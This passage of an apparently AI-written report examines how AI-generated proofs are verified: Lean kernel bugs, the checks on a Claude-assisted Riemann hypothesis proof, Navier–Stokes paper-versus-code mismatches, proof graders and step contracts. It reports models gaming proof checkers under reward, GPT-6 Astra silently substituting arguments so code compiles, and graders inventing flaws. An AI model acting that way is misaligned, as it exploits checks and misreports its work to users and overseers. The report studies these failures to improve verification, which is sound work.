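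Jeremy Chen had already reported the bug in nanoda, and it was fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested instead that models had recently become good enough to find this kind of bug. The two explanations call for different precautions. If the model had read the report, anyone still running the old nanoda was exposed once the bug became public, but if it found both bugs unaided, keeping up with fixes would not have been enough.

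### How much a second checker adds

De Moura had argued for independent checkers in March 2026, four months before the Collatz episode. Because Lean can export a proof as plain data, anyone can write another kernel and run the proof through it. In slides from June, the Lean project (2026) lists kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and explains that having several is useful because a disagreement between two exposes a bug that neither would have caught alone. De Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* adds a reason specific to AI. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so a model rewarded for getting proofs accepted will exploit every shortcut that the checker leaves open.

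The Collatz episode supports part of the argument. Two programs by different people had different bugs, as de Moura would expect, and the repaired nanoda should have rejected the disproof on the day it appeared. The Lean developers conclude that checking with an independent kernel still works if users run current versions of both kernels. That conclusion is fair, but the condition is demanding, because the second kernel protected only people who had updated it within the previous few days.

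Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in a million, and their bugs are unrelated. Both will then accept only one in a trillion of the proofs that go wrong by chance. That figure doesn't apply to a model that searches for anything the checkers will accept, because the search may find the one expression that exploits both bugs. A second checker still makes the search harder, since it requires two bugs instead of one, but nobody can put such a figure on the protection.

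The checkers must also be designed independently. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* supports using several kernels on the grounds that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Nanoda did not share the official kernel's fault, but lean4lean did, even though it is a separate kernel written in a different language, because its author had carried over that part of the official design.

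Lean is not unusually prone to bugs. Earlier in 2026, researchers working with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in Rocq, an older proof assistant (called Coq until recently) with a closely related logic. Together with the flaws revealed in July and September, these bugs suggest that proof assistants contained more faults than their users had assumed, and that language models are good at finding them. This ability helps developers, who can run the same models on their own code, but it also makes an AI-written proof a harder test for a kernel than a human-written one, because few mathematicians would have the patience or inclination to look for a missing type check.

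Proving that a checker is sound is a better remedy than adding more checkers. Because the lean4lean checker is itself a Lean program, theorems about it can be stated and proved in Lean. *Lean4Lean* (2026) reports some of these, but not yet a complete proof that the checker never accepts a falsehood. Although it is written in Lean, the checker runs only 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. By November, two other checkers, con-leche and con-ron, had complete soundness proofs, shortly before a much larger test.

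### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is first defined by an infinite sum, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. The sum converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and the other negative even numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2 and so lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane.

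The hypothesis matters because these zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their expected frequency. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is about 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error in estimating the number of primes up to x never grows much faster than the square root of x. Mathematicians have also proved many other theorems by assuming the hypothesis.

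On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page note and a Lean library, but no conventional paper. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the library contains 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. The serious work began on 6 October and the breakthrough came on 15 November. By the next day the method also covered a more general form of the hypothesis.

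Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the note at length. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and Claude then supplied most of what was needed in the full one. The argument derives from Stepanov's method for function fields, an algebraic setting with its own version of the hypothesis. That method relies on multiplicity, which means that a function can be zero several times over at one point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. Ideas from the simplified setting led Alpöge and Claude to try a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which imitates multiplicity. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X.

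The Lean code, rather than the note, is the reason to believe the theorem. The note's account of the proof may be right, but Alpöge warned in a footnote that he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them might make no sense.

### The checks on the Riemann proof

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on 21 November in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full. They applied four criteria that the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, had published eight days before the release: the theorem must be stated correctly, the code must compile, the code must prove the stated theorem, and the proof must be valid. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks, which were more detailed.

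Stating the Riemann hypothesis needed the least new work, because Mathlib already contained a definition called RiemannHypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes it as part of a larger project on the zeta function and related functions. It defines the hypothesis as the claim that whenever ζ(s) is zero, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, the real part of s is 1/2. Reviewers have to check details such as the exclusion of 1. Mathematicians leave the zeta function undefined at 1, but a Lean function must return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns one there and the hypothesis excludes that point.

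Specialists in Lean and in number theory had vetted this definition, and it was public well over a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have tailored it to the proof. Sutherland also tested whether the proof yields another statement known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, a test that an incorrect definition would probably fail. Compared with the rules that the AWS checker extracts from a policy document, this definition is about as faithful as a translation can be.

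Dozens of people then compiled the library without errors and obtained the same exported proof, and Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files. *Did you prove it?*, a guide from the Lean community to assessing such claims, explains that this is possible because a Lean project records the exact versions of Lean and of every library it uses. Successful compilation shows that nothing is missing and that everyone is examining the same object. It is weak evidence on its own, because the Collatz disproof also compiled and because compiling a project means running code that its author wrote.

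The checkers also had to establish that the library proves Mathlib's statement rather than a different one with the same name. In 17 million lines, someone could easily redefine a symbol, by accident or on purpose, so that a theorem labelled "Riemann hypothesis" meant something trivial. The community therefore wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and contains only the statement. Two independent tools compared that statement with the theorem in Alpöge's library and found them identical. One of the tools, comparator, takes a file that states the theorem without a proof, then checks whether the submitted library proves exactly that theorem. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the code addressed the real problem. The joint statement provides that confirmation.

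Sutherland also examined the axioms. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the library's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Alpöge had therefore not assumed the hypothesis or left any step unfinished.

The remaining step was to check the proof itself, which several programs accepted. The checkers ran on what the joint statement calls an inert export, a file that lists definitions and proof terms as data. A checker reads this file without executing any of the project's code, so malicious code in the Lean sources cannot interfere, which addresses the warning from 2023.

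| Checker | Fault in the Collatz episode | Formal proof that it is sound | Result on the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | Missing type check, since repaired | None cited | Accepted |
| nanoda | A different missing check, in an older version | None cited | Accepted in about 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Same fault as Lean's kernel | Partial | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| con-leche | None reported | Yes, relative to set theory | Accepted in about 3 minutes |
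| con-ron | None reported | Yes, relative to set theory | Accepted |

The log shows that five files exceeded lean4lean's limit on computing steps and passed once Sutherland raised it. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) also notes that on 22 November Sutherland was still running Lean's own kernel on the complete export, although the joint statement already listed that kernel among those that had checked it. Most likely, someone else's run had finished first. The discrepancy matters little because Sutherland had by then run the kernel on every file individually.

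The results from con-leche and con-ron are the most important because of what happened in July. According to the joint statement, each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. These proofs hold "relative to set theory", meaning they assume set theory is free of contradictions, as nearly all of modern mathematics does. They address both the risk that the checker's code omits a check, as Lean's kernel did, and the risk that Lean's logic is itself flawed. The compiler, the hardware and whatever program checked the soundness proofs must still be trusted.

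Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs at the same time. This is right except that the formal statement could also be wrong, even if every checker were perfect. The argument became less reassuring after a false proof passed two kernels together, but the checkers used in November were better. A false proof would have had to pass the newly repaired kernels and also two programs with proofs of soundness, which is hard to imagine. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields medalist, put his confidence at 98 or 99%, which seems a little cautious now that all the checks are in.

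The joint statement certifies only the classical Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland's checks also cover the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in regular sequences, such as the primes ending in 7. Mathematicians have similar conjectures about many wider families of functions. Alpöge wrote that he expects the method to prove one of these conjectures, the extended Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has checked a proof of it.

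### A proof that nobody fully understands

A mathematician who reads an ordinary proof learns both that a theorem is true and why. Mathematicians learned in a day that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they have barely begun to understand why. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of formal mathematics: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

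Alpöge is in much the same position. Mint (2026) quotes him as presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. In Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he concedes that the Lean code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and he suspects that much of it is unnecessary. None of this counts against the proof, because the kernel checks only that each step is valid, however redundant or ugly. But it does mean that mathematicians can learn almost nothing from the code that they could use elsewhere.

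Alpöge's note summarizing the code is no substitute for reading it, because the checkers verified only the code. If the note misdescribed what the 17 million lines do, every check would still have given the same result. The finished proof is also too long for anyone to read.

Anthropic had earlier announced a smaller result about the zeta function, which Claude found while trying to prove the full Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined the argument to see what was new and how it related to earlier work, while Claude and another member of staff formalised it in Lean. People therefore had both an explanation and a machine check of that result. The November proof was too big and arrived too fast for the same treatment.

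Several mathematicians are now trying to explain Alpöge's proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, and he has since circulated a draft that explains the methods. In October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the October proof mostly assembled ideas that people had already toyed with. His first impression is that Alpöge's proof does something quite different.

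Alessandro Maria Masullo has attempted a separate proof without AI in a manuscript of more than 900 pages. It may offer a second route, but he says it is far from ready.

Terence Tao argued over the summer that mathematicians should give less credit for proving a theorem first and more for digesting the proof, which for him includes explaining it, refereeing it and eventually finding the right version. The Riemann proof is a strong example in his favor. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports Eugenia Cheng's more extreme view that the result isn't mathematics at all, any more than flying a helicopter to the top of Everest is mountaineering. That seems too strong, because theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now hold unconditionally, and mathematicians can rely on them without knowing how the proof works. But she is right that most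 people who wanted this problem solved cared more about understanding why the hypothesis is true than about confirming that it is.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A Lean library on a personal website doesn't obviously meet the publication requirement. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* report that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC in early December that the rules predated AI and that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize. Even if it decides in his favour, the two-year wait rules out an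 award before the end of 2028.

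## The Navier–Stokes proof and its formal version

Alpöge's four-page note on the Riemann hypothesis was too short to be mistaken for the argument that Lean had checked. In September 2026 OpenAI had published a Navier–Stokes proof as both a full-length paper and a Lean version. A month later, three researchers showed that the two contain different arguments, although readers could easily assume that the code checked the paper.

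The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The problem is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that a blow-up is possible. In its solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest, and a vortex forms that gets narrower and faster until the equations break down. The official wording of the problem allows such a force. Joseph Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls the route to the $1 million prize "a controversial loophole", apparently because of the force. Lean can't settle that dispute, because it is about the problem's intended meaning.

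An unreleased model, running as about 10,000 agents at once, found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as significantly less capable, then produced and verified the Lean version in 17 hours.

Mathematicians relied heavily on the Lean version because the paper was hard to read. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that they believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was "not written for humans". In Science News's *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins, said he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human side".

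### Proving a theorem and translating a proof

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that are both called autoformalisation. The first is to produce any formal proof of a theorem already stated correctly in Lean. An AI system may use a written proof as a guide, and it succeeds if Lean accepts the result without "sorry" or extra axioms. The second is to translate a whole written argument faithfully, so that every definition, lemma and proof keeps its meaning. Lean's acceptance of the formal proof shows that the written proof is correct only if the translation is faithful.

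To show the difference, the team gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a false proof. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. According to the false proof, the polynomial has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so that

x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

and neither factor on the right is ever negative in this range. Both claims are wrong. At x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The double root is actually at 1, which gives (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem follows from this factorisation, because a square can't be negative and x + 1 isn't negative when x ≥ −1.

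The team asked Astra to write the false argument in Lean as code that compiles. It returned a correct proof with the double root in the right place. A proof of that kind looks like this:

```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have key : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [key]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The command "ring" checks the factorisation by multiplying it out. It would fail on the false factorisation, so a model must change the argument to produce working code. Unless the model points out the change, a user who sees the code compile may conclude that her own proof was right.

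Astra also replaced a correct proof with a different one. The theorem was that the diagonal entries of the square of a symmetric matrix (a grid of numbers that mirrors itself across its diagonal) never add up to less than zero. The written proof changes coordinates so that everything off the diagonal becomes zero, then adds the squares of what remains. Astra's Lean proof skips the change of coordinates and adds the squares of all the original entries. Both proofs are correct, but Lean checked only Astra's.

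### Two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof

Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper concerns a function F that repeats in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern. An operator N takes the rate of change of a function along one fixed direction, and N⁻¹ reverses this. The lemma limits how large N⁻¹F and its derivatives can be. If ‖F‖ₘ stands for the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches, the two versions are:

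Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K may depend on m but not on F. For example, to control two derivatives of N⁻¹F, the paper uses six derivatives of F and the Lean code uses seven.

The Lean code uses an extra derivative because, after setting one aside for reversing N, it applies a result that uses four more, although three would be enough. Both proofs split F into waves and add up bounds on their sizes. Reversing N can enlarge a wave of frequency k by a factor of up to a constant times 1 + |k|, which uses up one derivative. In the paper, the other three derivatives leave a bound of (1 + |k|)⁻³ on each wave, and these bounds have a finite sum in two dimensions because the power is greater than two.

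The Lean bound is weaker because it requires more information about F. The paper's sharper bound looks right, since the calculation behind it is short and standard, but Lean has not checked it. Bastounis and colleagues found the same fifth derivative in several related parts of the code.

The other mismatch occurs in a proof that two solutions of the same flow problem must be identical. The proof takes the difference between the two velocities within a region of radius R and limits how much the difference in pressure contributes near the region's edge, a quantity called the pressure flux. B measures the size of the velocity difference in the region, and A measures how steeply it varies. The bounds on the pressure flux are:

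Paper: (C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)B^(3/4)]

Lean: C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)B^(3/4)]

The last terms match once the paper's 1/R is multiplied in, but A appears only in the Lean bound. Removing it would require a bound on A in terms of B. The paper's inequality bounds B in terms of A instead, so the Lean bound doesn't give the paper's.

The arguments also differ. The paper cites a published theorem about the operators that recover pressure from velocity. The Lean code uses a more elementary property of the same operators, which requires an extra derivative and so introduces A. Astra probably used that property because it is easier to prove from scratch. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the paper's bound holds at "almost every" moment, meaning with negligible exceptions.

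### What the Lean code supports

According to Bastounis and colleagues, the Lean code shows that the theorem is true but doesn't verify the paper's argument for it. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they want it to go through the same peer review as any other proof, because a lemma or an intermediate step could be false even though the theorem is true.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs and, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, also confirmed the discrepancy. The reply is plausible, but it largely concedes the point, because if there are two proofs, Lean has checked only one of them, and mathematicians have been trying to understand the other.

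OpenAI describes the Lean files in its code repository as formalisations of "the results presented" in the paper. Lemma 8.6 and the pressure-flux bound are among those results, so a reader would reasonably expect to find them in the code. OpenAI could reply that the phrase means only the main theorems.

The team goes too far, however, when it writes that a correct formal proof gives no information about whether the written one is correct. Lean has ruled out one way the paper's proof could be wrong, which is that the theorem is false. The Lean code also has recognisable counterparts to the paper's lemmas, so its success is some evidence that the paper's overall plan works, though it doesn't guarantee that any particular step is correct.

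Both mismatches might be easy to repair. OpenAI could prove the four-derivative bound in Lean, or change the paper to use five and check that the later steps still work. It could also replace the paper's pressure-flux argument with the one in the code. If the formal lemmas matched the written ones, Lean would have established every lemma in the paper, even where the formal and written proofs differed. A reader would then need to check only the reasoning inside each written proof.

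Researchers have little incentive to do this work before they announce a result. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on a computational complexity blog, describes Lean as a new kind of time-stamp that lets people claim a theorem before writing it up in an explainable way. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on related equations, held back one of his results because its Lean verification hadn't finished. That is a sensible precaution, but it puts the effort into establishing the theorem rather than into the explanation that other mathematicians will read.

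### The impossibility theorem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They imagine a textbook author who chooses a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if n exists.

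Suppose p is x₁ + x₂ − n. Whatever n is, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 solve the equation, so there is no n without a solution and r does not exist. Lean can still accept a translation of the author's remark, because its function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. This makes r equal to 1, and (1 + 1)² equals 1 + 2 + 1.

Now suppose p is x₁ + x₂ + 1 − n. This equation has no solution when n is 0, so n really is 0 and r is 1. Lean would assign r the same value in both cases, but only the second translation would be faithful, because in the first Lean has proved a fact about a number that the author failed to define.

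A translator that always gives the right answer would have to tell such cases apart. The team proves that no program can do this for every polynomial with at least nine unknowns. The proof uses the classic result that, for any program, one can write a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. Asking whether the equation has no solution for some n is therefore the same as asking whether the program runs forever on some input.

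That question is harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program stops on a given input, which no program can solve in general. Adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of n can make the question harder still. The team concludes that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem", meaning any problem at a finite level on their scale of difficulty.

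The theorem applies only to a translator that must always either produce a faithful translation or declare that none exists. A translator could instead return "I can't tell", as the AWS checker does when its translations disagree. The theorem doesn't limit how often such a translator could succeed on the texts mathematicians write.

The result also depends on treating a text about an undefined number as untranslatable. A translator could write "such an n exists" as a separate claim in Lean and mark it as unproved if the author gave no proof. This would expose the gap without the translator having to decide whether the claim is true. Real authors usually give some reason that an object exists before using it, and the translator could translate that reason too.

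People presumably can't solve the halting problem either, yet mathematicians have carefully translated many texts into Lean. The theorem also doesn't explain the two Navier–Stokes mismatches, since neither involves an undefined object. Both fit the team's simpler explanation, given elsewhere, that a system judged only on whether Lean accepts its code isn't rewarded for preserving the written argument.

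The textbook example does point to a practical danger. Lean fills in default values in other places too, such as defining 1/0 as 0. If a paper divides by a quantity that might be zero, the Lean version may compile even though the author never ruled zero out. A reviewer can look for such cases without solving the halting problem.

### How well faithful translation works in practice

A project at Meta gives some idea of how often translation fails on real texts. In spring 2026 the company announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 verified declarations and 500,000 lines of code. Meta's researchers knew that a translation can compile without being faithful, so they also checked for faithfulness, but they left most of that checking to other AI models.

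Bastounis and colleagues recount that Lean users who inspected the results harshly criticised them. Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalised, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find one without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. In the algebraic geometry book, where Meta claimed about 60%, Brian Nugent found that the system had proved exactly the results already in Mathlib and failed on everything else.

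These are forum comments on individual books, not a systematic audit of all 26, and the team quotes only critics. But the gap between 56% and 0% is too large for strict marking to explain. It suggests that the checking models missed many of the same errors as the translating models.

Another option is to translate the Lean code back into English and compare the result with the original. The team objects that someone would then have to check that the new English text matches the code and that its reasoning matches the original. That is true if a language model does the translation. Software that uses fixed patterns, like the kind AWS uses to display its rules, would make the first check easier, but it would produce very long and tedious text for a proof of this size.

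Asking a model to look for differences seems more promising. OpenAI used Astra to write the Lean version, and Astra could find faults in it when someone asked the right question. When the team said they were concerned about Lemma 8.6, it found the missing derivative in 3 minutes and 24 seconds and identified the relevant lines of code. It took about as long to explain the difference in the pressure-flux bound.

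Two successes aren't enough to estimate how many mismatches Astra would miss, or how many it would invent for a user who expects to find some. The team had to check Astra's answers by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that the discrepancy was found only after two weeks of detailed checking. Checking the whole paper this way would take far longer. The team thinks OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, very likely has substantial mismatches too.

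A long argument is much harder to check than a central statement such as the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib has no vetted version of the hundreds of intermediate claims in a new paper. In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) had warned in June that the difficulty with formalisations is translating between the computer's version and the human one. They suggest that mathematical organisations could require human descriptions of the central arguments in AI-generated proofs, as well as formal verification where appropriate.

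### Proofs without a formal version

If a proof has no Lean version, someone has to judge the written argument directly. This avoids the translation problem, but it depends on the reader noticing every serious mistake. Hindustan Times describes three results that OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026. One was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The conjecture concerns how little space a thin needle needs to point in every direction. Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. OpenAI released the model's output for both so that experts could start working out what the results mean.

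The third result concerned Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI claims its model has proved that the theory "exists", meaning that it has a sound mathematical foundation. Proving this is part of another Millennium Prize problem. But the company has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

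Outsiders can confirm the Navier–Stokes theorem by running the Lean code, whatever they think of the paper. When a written proof comes without Lean code, they can at least search it for errors. For Yang–Mills they can currently do neither, so they have only the company's word. The committee may well be right to be cautious, but five people are reviewing a manuscript seven times as long as the Navier–Stokes paper, which specialists were struggling to understand weeks after its release.

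Developers hope that AI models can take over some of this reading. DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, includes a model trained to grade written proofs. Human experts scored proofs of competition problems 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were sound overall but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were seriously flawed. DeepSeek then rewarded the grader for explaining what was wrong with a proof and giving the same score as the experts. It used the grader's scores to train a model that writes proofs and looks for flaws in its own work before submitting it.

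The case for such graders is strong. They read the same text as a mathematician, so a translator can't repair a mistake unnoticed before the check begins. They can also work in areas where Mathlib lacks the needed definitions, and criticise specific steps in ordinary language. DeepSeek reported that its system, given a large amount of computing time, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a very difficult contest for university students. Training a model to find gaps in proofs therefore seems to help it write better ones.

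But a grader lacks the soundness of Lean's kernel. DeepSeek found that its grader could correctly give a bad proof a low score while inventing the flaws it cited. DeepSeek then trained the grader using a language model that checked whether the cited flaws were real. This improved the criticisms, but the checker can also make mistakes. A model trained to get high scores from a grader may also learn to write proofs that hide their gaps.

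Long research proofs are also a much harder test for graders than competition problems. A grader that wrongly objected to one page in a hundred would raise about 11 false alarms in the 1,147-page Yang–Mills manuscript, and experts would have to investigate each one. Its approval of the other pages would be of little use if it missed a single fatal error.

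## Reasoning written as a program

Anyone checking a written argument has to judge every step. If a model writes its reasoning as a program instead, a computer carries out the steps, and nobody has to check the arithmetic. The program may still be wrong. How far a user can trust the answer depends on whether the computer only runs the program or also checks each step as it runs, and on whether a proof covers every possible run.

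### Running the program

Gao and colleagues popularised this approach in 2023 with program-aided language models. The model reads a word problem and writes a short Python program, and an interpreter runs the program to get the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, OpenAI's Codex scored 72.0% this way and 65.6% with an ordinary chain of thought. When the team put much larger numbers into the same problems, Codex scored 61.2% with programs and 23.1% with a chain of thought. The problems still required the same reasoning, so most of the extra gap came from Codex's arithmetic errors in the chain of thought. Current models make far fewer of these errors but still use interpreters for long calculations.

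An interpreter can't tell whether the model set up the right calculation. Suppose a shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount, and someone asks for the original price. A model might write:

```
sale_price = 40
original_price = sale_price * 1.2
print(original_price)
```

The program runs without error and prints 48. But the discount was 20% of the original price, not 20% of $40. If the original price is p, then 0.8p = 40, so p = 40 / 0.8 = 50. A $48 shirt would have sold for $38.40.

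Python would have raised an error for a misspelled variable or a division by zero, but multiplying 40 by 1.2 is valid code. The program still makes the mistake easier to find, because a reader can see the 1.2 and ask where it came from.

A developer could also have the model add a check that stops the program if the answer doesn't fit the question:

```
assert original_price * 0.8 == sale_price
```

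This check would catch the error, but a model that treats adding 20% as undoing a 20% discount might write `original_price / 1.2 == sale_price` instead, and $48 would pass.

### Checking each step as it runs

In *Forethought*, Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) build checks like these into a system for tool use. Three of the four authors work at CoreThink AI. Their system splits each request into small operations. Ordinary code handles those that fixed rules can define, such as putting tasks in order, and five small language models, each trained for one job, handle the rest.

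Every operation has an output contract, a set of conditions its output must meet. A contract might require a particular data format, or that any name the model extracts appears in the source text. If an output breaks its contract, the system retries, switches to a fallback, or stops and reports which operation failed.

In one of the team's examples, an airline customer asks to correct the passenger name on reservation G2LTC4 to James Nguyen. The reservation currently says Ethan Nguyen. The system works as follows:

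1. A small model splits the request into two tasks, which are to retrieve the reservation and to update the name. The contract requires each task to match an available tool, and the tasks together to cover the whole request.
2. Code sets up a scratchpad, which stores facts from the conversation and from completed tasks.
3. A small model marks the update as dependent on the retrieval. Code checks that the dependencies don't form a circle, then puts the retrieval first.
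4. The retrieval has no prerequisites, so it runs, and the scratchpad now contains the passenger's date of birth, 2 August 1998.
5. The update requires the reservation and the date of birth. Code finds both in the scratchpad and lets the task proceed.
6. A small model selects the airline's update tool. The system takes the new name from the customer's message and the date of birth from the scratchpad, and it makes the call only once every input has a value.

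The customer never mentioned a date of birth. A model working from memory might have invented one or left it blank, but the code guarantees that the system never makes a call with a missing input. It also guarantees that the run ends, because the system limits every loop and retry.

The code can't guarantee that the inputs are right. Suppose the reservation also included James's sister, and the system sent her date of birth. A contract that checked only that the date was real and came from the right record would accept it. Similarly, a contract requiring the shirt's original price to be more than $40 would accept $48.

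Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that an output can meet its contract and still be wrong, but they haven't measured how often this happens. The contracts also cover only the record of these steps. A separate language model writes the final response from that record and may ignore parts of it.

The team tested the system on six sets of tool-calling tasks. Three cover customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, two come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), and the last is LiveMCPBench. The baselines were direct prompting, GEPA (which automatically searches for a better prompt), and Recursive Language Models (in which the model writes and runs Python code to inspect its input). The table gives average scores out of 100.

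| Model that writes the response | Direct prompting | GEPA | Recursive Language Models | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.3 | 71.2 | 57.8 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.2 | not tested | not tested | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 34.9 | not tested | not tested | 72.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.2 | 56.6 | 22.1 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.7 | 35.7 | 1.1 | 72.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

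Forethought raised the average score of all five models that the team tested with and without it, with a median relative gain of 32%. With Forethought, Kimi scored within a tenth of a point of Opus 4.7, a much larger model. That difference is too small to be meaningful because each score comes from a single run. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.1 because its programs crashed on three of the six tests, which shows how much code execution depends on a model's ability to write working code.

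The contracts seem to matter a great deal. Removing them from the gpt-oss-120b version, along with the prerequisite checks and recovery steps, lowered the average on three of the tests from 77.7 to 39.1. Direct prompting scored 59.3 on the same tests, so splitting up the task without checking the pieces was worse than not splitting it up. With Haiku, the average fell from 82.4 to 66.4, still slightly above direct prompting. Because the team removed all three features together, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the contracts alone.

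The comparison with direct prompting isn't quite fair, because Forethought adds five specially trained models with 12 billion weights each. These added models probably explain why such different response models all score in the seventies. The team worked through 300 scenarios by hand and derived 16,502 training examples from them. They haven't tested whether Forethought works on unfamiliar sets of tools.

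The paper also doesn't report how much text the system generates, how long a request takes or what it costs to run. The system almost certainly costs more than prompting the same model directly, though it may still be cheaper than using a top model.

The BFCL benchmark's answer key had errors. In some tasks, the user gives city names but the reference answer uses airport codes without looking them up, so the automatic marker penalised systems that looked them up. After three annotators corrected such cases, the score for Haiku with Forethought on that test rose from 73.0 to 91.5. Nobody has independently audited the corrections, so the table uses the original scores.

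### Checking a whole plan

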